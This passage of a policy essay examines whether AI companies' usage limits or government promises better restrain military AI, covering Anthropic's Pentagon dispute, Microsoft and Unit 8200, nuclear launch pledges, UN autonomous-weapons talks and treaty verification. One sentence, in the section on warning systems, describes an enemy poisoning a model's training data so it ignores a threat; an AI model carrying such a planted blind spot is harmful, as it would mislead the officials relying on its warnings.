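Users disagree about whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Another US official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the government platform, which had no way to build agents or connect to email, so this is weak evidence that the Pentagon is worse off without Claude in particular. It does suggest that integrating a model properly takes longer than just installing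 it.

A second refusal would probably cause less delay than the first. The Pentagon now has models from several companies on its networks and staff who know how to use them, so it could move work from one to another without starting again. A ten-month delay would give Congress time to put a limit into an annual defense bill if it wanted to, but a delay of a few weeks would not.

### Evidence that suppliers have leverage

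The first argument that Anthropic had leverage is that the government badly wanted its products. Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation. Soon after Anthropic announced its cybersecurity model, Mythos, in April, officials from several agencies were talking to the company about using it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Department of War, which had just declared Anthropic a danger to its systems.

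Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials on 17 April and met Trump twice at the end of September. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that the administration did not entirely agree about the company. The refusal did not ruin Anthropic, which went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A company whose product nobody else can match seems able to refuse the Pentagon and survive, and the government may well come back to it.

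The refusal may also have improved the terms other companies could get. OpenAI's agreement addresses the same two subjects, and it tightened the surveillance terms after a public backlash that would hardly have happened without Anthropic's example. According to Newsmax, a company in the May group obtained a clause on human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Michael told CNBC that guardrails were "negotiable" with all the companies, a much softer position than Hegseth's order that contracts contain no such constraints. This seems the best argument for refusing, because a supplier that takes the contract instead may have to explain in public why it accepted weaker limits.

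Most of this evidence can also be read less favorably. In April, Anthropic had something the government urgently wanted and gave some of it to national security customers for free. There is no public sign that the government accepted Anthropic's two limits in return. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment", so he could want the model without reopening the contract. On 5 March, while Amodei was saying that the two sides had discussed ways to keep working together, Michael posted that there was no active negotiation, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In October, he ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon, according to Stan (2026), *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

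Michael repeated the supply chain charge on CNBC the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that the company bars "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", which are not the two limits that the courts described. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not rule out other uses, and it differs a little from the unqualified statement of October. If the Pentagon still uses Claude for something, Anthropic has some leverage left, though none over war.

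Employees also put pressure on companies, most famously over Google's work on Project Maven in 2018. After the petition and the resignations, Google let the contract expire and promised not to build weapons. The promise lasted almost seven years, which is a real achievement for a protest, but it did not stop Maven. Other contractors took over, Palantir turned it into the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, and analysts there later used Claude to help identify potential targets. In the last week of April 2026, hundreds of Google employees again asked Sundar Pichai to keep Google's AI out of classified work, arguing that harm could happen there without their knowledge, but Google was on the Pentagon's list by that Friday.

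### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with Israeli intelligence is the clearest case of a supplier cutting off a military customer. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit had collected huge numbers of calls since 2022 and kept much of the recordings in a data center in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza.

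Microsoft did not discover this itself. In May 2025 it had announced that a review found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted it could not see everything its customers did. After the August report it hired outside lawyers and looked again. It examined its own business records rather than the unit's files, because it had promised customers privacy. The records supported parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

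On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity. Microsoft employees had campaigned for a much broader break and occupied Smith's office that August, and the company had fired several of them. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the journalists, who supplied the specific facts.

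The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. It also cited intelligence sources who said the unit planned to store them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions. If the report is right, the refusal interrupted the storage of the recordings for a few days at most. Losing Microsoft's AI services may have been more inconvenient, but there is no public account of how the unit replaced them.

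Microsoft suffered nothing like Anthropic's punishment. Israel had no realistic way to threaten the rest of such a large company's business, whereas the Pentagon could threaten every American contractor that used Claude. A supplier therefore seems freest to refuse smaller foreign customers, and least free to refuse its own government if that government is a superpower.

### States that buy nothing from these companies

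A supplier has no such leverage over a government that was never its customer. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not affect a Chinese agency that runs DeepSeek on its own servers. Chinese AI companies are also unlikely to refuse their own government, because the country's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to support state intelligence work. In the earlier calculation, *p* is therefore close to zero for every Chinese supplier to that government, whatever the supplier's engineers think.

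A poorer state with no AI industry is not necessarily easier to restrain, even though it must get its models from abroad. American companies probably should refuse to sell to its secret police, but the secret police could then download an open model for free. They would have no contract or usage policy, and no supplier that might learn from the news how they were using the model.

Whether to publish a model's weights is the only company decision that affects all these governments. Meta's release of Llama helped Chinese military researchers more than any sales contract could have. A developer that keeps its weights closed and secure denies everyone that particular model, but it delays their access to the capability by about four months, by Epoch AI's estimate.

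## What governments have promised each other on nuclear launch and weapons

An agreement between governments can restrain even states that buy nothing from AI companies, because each state makes promises about its own forces, whoever wrote their software. It is fairer to compare the companies' rules with the promises governments have actually made than with an ideal treaty that nobody has signed. Some of those promises are weak, and the Soviet Union broke one on an enormous scale.

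### Promises on nuclear launch

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's account. China's account included the same point. The two presidents signed no joint document, so the promise is political rather than legal, and Biden left office two months later.

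France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised more in 2022. In a paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, they committed to keeping "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This was also a political promise, but the word "informing" extends it to the warnings and advice that a leader receives before deciding.

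The US Congress put part of the principle into law in December 2024. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Only Congress can repeal the section, but it is a statement of policy that uses the word "should" and sets no penalty for a breach.

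The promise with the most support came from states that have no nuclear weapons. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt resolution 80/23, which is not legally binding. It demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

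None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international affairs in Singapore, summarizes the reasons these governments gave. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out the potential benefits of AI in command systems, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan complained that the text ignored both risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems.

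Three governments voted against a demand close to their own 2022 pledge. None of them withdrew the pledge or said it voted no because it wanted machines to launch missiles. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-armed states wanted to keep even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. If so, they were more worried about who sets the rule than about its content.

India's position supports this reading. India abstained in 2025 but told a UN disarmament debate on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans," according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore endorsed the principle in public, although the UN vote shows none of them doing so.

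| Promise | Made by | What humans must control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper | France, United Kingdom, United States | Critical actions that inform or carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons | Political |
| November 2024 statement | United States, China | The decision | Political |
| Fiscal 2025 defense act | US Congress | Carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy in a statute |
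| Resolution 80/23 | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | Command, control and communications systems | Non-binding resolution |
| October 2026 statement | India | The decision | Political |

### What "human control" leaves open

Governments' promises are most consistent about the last step, when a person gives the order. The leader who gives it has usually seen very little directly. Satellites detect heat from a rocket, and software determines whether it is a missile. Other software estimates how many missiles there are and where they will land. Staff, perhaps using a planning tool, prepare a short list of responses. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so the leader may have only a few minutes to choose one.

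If AI did every job in this chain except the last, the Biden–Xi statement would arguably still be satisfied. The statute would be too, since it concerns what happens after the president has decided. Only the 2022 paper and resolution 80/23 clearly apply to the earlier steps, and neither specifies how much a person must do at each one.

The earlier steps matter because a president can have full control of the decision and still be badly wrong about the facts. Suppose a warning system catches every real attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, false alarms are ten times as common as attacks, so the chance that an alarm is real is about 1 in 11. A president who knows only that the system is "99.999% accurate" might assume that an attack was almost certain.

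In the best-known false alarm, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a mistake, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The system had probably registered sunlight on clouds as rocket flames. Petrov knew the system was new and could think about why its report looked odd. If a model had combined the satellite data with other sources and shown him a single conclusion with high confidence, he would have had less reason to doubt it. A better model might also have recognized the sunlight, which is the sort of benefit the French, British and American governments wanted the resolution to mention.

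RSIS lists several reasons to doubt that better models will solve the problem. There have been no nuclear wars from which a model could learn to tell real attacks from false alarms, so developers have little realistic data to train or test it with. An enemy might corrupt the training data so that the model ignores a particular threat, possibly without anyone noticing until a crisis. People under pressure also tend to trust a machine's recommendation because it seems objective. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, but it could equally lead them to expect faster decisions.

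The Biden–Xi sentence is also ambiguous about timing. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, the leaders would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost, officers in a bunker would gain the authority to launch. Replacing those officers with software would leave activation as the only human decision, and it might come hours before anyone knew whether an attack was happening. A government could call that human control. Most supporters of the principle would presumably disagree, but the sentence does not settle the question.

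Leaders will probably find the launch promise the easiest to keep, because they have their own reasons for not letting a machine start a war. They have less reason to keep software out of the warning system, where it may be useful. The shortest promises therefore cover what governments are least tempted to do, though a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might be tempted to let a machine launch.

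### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Armies have a much stronger incentive to automate the choice of ordinary targets. A drone that can attack without a radio link keeps working when the enemy jams radio signals, and one operator can send out many at once. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and a few other arms.

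Most states want a rule on autonomous weapons. On 6 November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution on them by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China and Türkiye, which both export military drones, were among those that abstained.

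The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that international humanitarian law and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. The Assembly also asked the convention's members to finish a set of elements for an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations." This request is quite cautious and doesn't forbid any weapon, but the opponents still would not vote for the resolution.

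In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 states in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than the 156 in the same committee a year earlier. The 164 votes of December 2025 are not the right comparison because they came from the full Assembly. But more votes from countries that already agree will not do much while the United States, Russia and Israel, which all have serious weapons programs, remain opposed.

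The United States voted for a broader resolution on AI in the military in 2024 but against a similar one in November 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US explanation that the 2025 text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with "centralized control over a critical technology." That resolution authorized a three-day meeting to exchange views, and the US objection to it suggests that a treaty ban is a long way off.

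The convention's members set up a group of government experts, which does the detailed work in Geneva. In early September 2026 the group agreed on a non-binding text about regulating or banning autonomous weapons, which *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (The News International, 2026) called a breakthrough. The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross had been hoping for progress at the next step, the convention's review conference in November. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reported their joint appeal, in which they warned that the world was close to "a moral red line" of machines that target people autonomously, but did not ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon.

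Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiating binding rules. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed the proposal, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. The convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block the proposal. The members instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

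Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He expects the talks to work out which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states can regulate.

The choice of verb may matter less than the campaigners fear, because the experts can draft the same clauses whether they are negotiating or elaborating. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that they will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The consensus rule is a larger problem because it will still apply in 2028. The United States or Russia could accept the draft as a declaration of good intentions but block it as a treaty, however it is worded. The Red Cross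 regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), accepted that the glass might be half empty.

Members of the same convention, under the same consensus rule, adopted a protocol in 1995 banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had widely used them. The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol. Blinding lasers were easy to define and armies could manage without them, whereas engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and several armies think they will lose without it.

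The majority could leave the Geneva talks and write its own treaty, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. That would avoid the veto, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, although the ban did make mines less respectable and much less common. Members can also withdraw. When the General Assembly voted to support the mine treaty in December 2025, several countries, notably neighbors of Russia, were reportedly preparing to leave it.

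Direct talks between Washington and Beijing might be quicker than either route. The United States announced an AI dialogue with China in September 2026, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. There is no public sign that the dialogue has covered nuclear launch or autonomous weapons. The channel might help if a military AI system malfunctioned near the other side's forces, but it would not limit what either side builds.

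### One treaty without inspectors and one with them

The AI talks are too recent to show whether governments keep promises like these. Biological and chemical weapons provide a longer record. Each is covered by a treaty that binds states and applies to whatever tools a weapons program uses. A state that used an AI model to design a pathogen as a weapon would break the Biological Weapons Convention, regardless of who trained the model or what threshold it had crossed.

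President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies.

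The Soviet Union was also expanding the largest biological weapons program in history. The program employed tens of thousands of people, including at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to inspect the plant. It could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

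The program came to light through people rather than procedures. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow with what he had told them, and in 1991 their experts visited four sites, where their hosts evaded many questions. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet program had existed. By then the breach of the treaty had lasted 17 years.

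The Biological Weapons Convention bound governments and clearly prohibited biological weapons, but the Soviet Union ran its Biopreparat weapons program anyway. Members later spent years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets of American companies and biodefense laboratories. The treaty still has no inspectors. In recent years the US State Department has accused Russia of keeping an offensive program, which Russia denies, and no independent body has the power to check.

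By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch. Members declared more than 72,000 metric tons. The United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles.

The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical companies, under rules that combine a ban with thresholds. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make some inks and also mustard gas. A plant that makes or uses more than one metric ton of it in a year must report this through its government, and plants above ten tons are open to routine inspection. These thresholds only determine which plants are monitored, and the ban on using the chemical for weapons applies to any amount. Each member must also pass laws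 that make companies and citizens on its territory obey the treaty.

States could still cheat despite inspections. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, but UN and OPCW investigators concluded that its forces released sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. In 2018, the convention's members responded by giving the OPCW itself the power to identify who had used chemical weapons, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These penalties were mild, but Syria could not keep its responsibility in doubt for as long as the Soviet Union had after Sverdlovsk.

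Two treaties are a small sample, and they differed in more than verification. Chemical weapons were often less useful to modern armies than conventional ones, and the Cold War was over by the time states agreed to inspections. But Sverdlovsk is strong evidence that a state can break an unverified promise for many years without its rivals being able to prove it.

### Why software is harder to inspect than a chemical plant

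An inspector can use a chemical plant's tanks, pipes and deliveries to compare what went in with what came out. A sample may contain traces of a forbidden chemical long after production has stopped. Rebuilding a dismantled plant takes months, and the work is often visible in satellite images.

If a nuclear-armed state let foreign inspectors check that no AI system can order a launch, the inspectors could examine the installed software, but they would first have to be sure that the state would use the same software in a war. A technician could load a forbidden version the next morning from a pocket-sized drive, and the copying would leave no visible trace.

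A hash, a short code that a computer calculates from all the software's data, could help a little. Changing even one character of the software produces a different hash, so inspectors could record the hash on their first visit and check it on the next without reading the software. But the state owns the computer that calculates the hash, and a dishonest state could program it to display the old one. The inspectors would need hardware that both sides trusted, and even then they would learn only that the software matched on the days they visited.

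Inspectors might also find nothing wrong with the software, because the same model can recommend a launch to an officer or send the order itself, depending on how engineers connect it to the rest of the system. The difference may be a single setting. Inspectors would have to study the connections, the officers' procedures and what happens when an officer does not respond in time. Even then, they could not establish whether the officer would think about the recommendation or just approve it, and that thinking is a large part of what "human control" is supposed to mean.

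The hardest problem is secrecy. A chemical company may lose some business if an inspector leaks its process, but a state that reveals how its nuclear command system works may show an enemy how to disable it. More transparency could plausibly increase the danger here, because the fear of losing the ability to retaliate could make both sides quicker to launch. RSIS points out that nuclear-armed states have been consistently reluctant to disclose anything about these systems.

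These problems make AI more like biological weapons than chemical ones. Biological weapons programs can also be small, use the same equipment as legitimate work and remove evidence quickly, which is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention never got inspectors. Autonomous weapons pose a similar problem, because a drone that requires human approval for each attack may need only a software update to attack without it. Armies would want to keep that option for when their radios fail.

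Some partial checks seem feasible. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. States could look for a similar method for command systems, such as a physical switch between the computers and the launch equipment that only a person can close. Inspectors could examine the switch without reading any code, but this would verify only the last step and leave the warning software uninspected.

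Governments could also publish their procedures, invite each other to exercises and protect officials who report violations. Pasechnik's defection suggests that protecting these officials might be the most useful measure. A secret program to automate nuclear launch would need many engineers and officers, some of whom would probably be frightened by it. But none of these measures would be nearly as effective as chemical weapons inspections, and a government determined to cheat probably could.

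### Whether company limits are all there is

The record so far is easy to criticize. No binding agreement keeps AI out of nuclear command, and the nuclear-armed states would not vote even for a non-binding one. The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defense. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's latest review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to the Jiji Press report *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The talks on autonomous weapons will continue for at least two more years. A promise that nobody can verify may also do little besides make governments look responsible.

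The critic can add that company limits already exist. OpenAI's contract names mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a contract is at least a legal document. Anthropic lost a great deal of business over its limits, and it is hard to name a government that has recently given up as much to defend a principle about military AI. A company's contract looks like a more serious constraint than an empty statement from a summit.

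This objection is right that many of the promises are weak today, but its conclusion is less convincing, because a government's weak promise has uses that a company's limit lacks.

Other people can strengthen a commitment after it is made. The record on human control over nuclear launch is short but encouraging. In 2022 three governments pledged to maintain that control. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the pledge. China did so in Lima that November, at least for the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in December Congress wrote a related policy into law. None of these steps bound the whole group, but the earlier ones made the later ones easier. Limits on chemical weapons also grew stronger, over a longer period. In 1925 states agreed not to use them in war, with no inspectors and many reservations, and the full ban with inspections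 took effect in 1997.

A timetable of seventy-two years is not reassuring, because software for command systems will improve much sooner than that. Some weak promises also never become stronger. The reply shows that a government's promise can become a real constraint, but it doesn't show that this one will.

A promise also gives people something to cite. When Pasechnik defected, London and Washington could accuse Moscow of breaking a treaty it had signed, which is a much stronger complaint than objecting to its laboratories. An American senator who learned that the Pentagon planned to automate part of the launch procedure could point to section 1638 and ask why. Resolution 80/23 is weaker, but in it the Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish national policies on human control, and diplomats can ask every year where those policies are. The public can also criticize a government for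 ignoring a supplier's terms, but the government can answer, as the Pentagon did, that it never accepted them.

The most important difference between these promises and a company's limits is reciprocity. A general who gives up an autonomous weapon wants to know what the enemy is giving up. Anthropic's limits would have restrained only the American side, and the Pentagon could reasonably dislike that. Only the American and Chinese governments can offer each other restraint in return for restraint.

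Reciprocity depends on each side believing the other, so verification is again a problem. It is a severe one for autonomous weapons, because a side that cheats might win battles, but a milder one for nuclear launch. If a state secretly automated its launch procedure, its rival would be in more danger but would gain nothing by doing the same, since two machines that can start a war are worse for everyone than one. A promise to keep humans in charge of launching would therefore be worth keeping even if the other side might be lying, and it is the promise that governments have come closest to making together.
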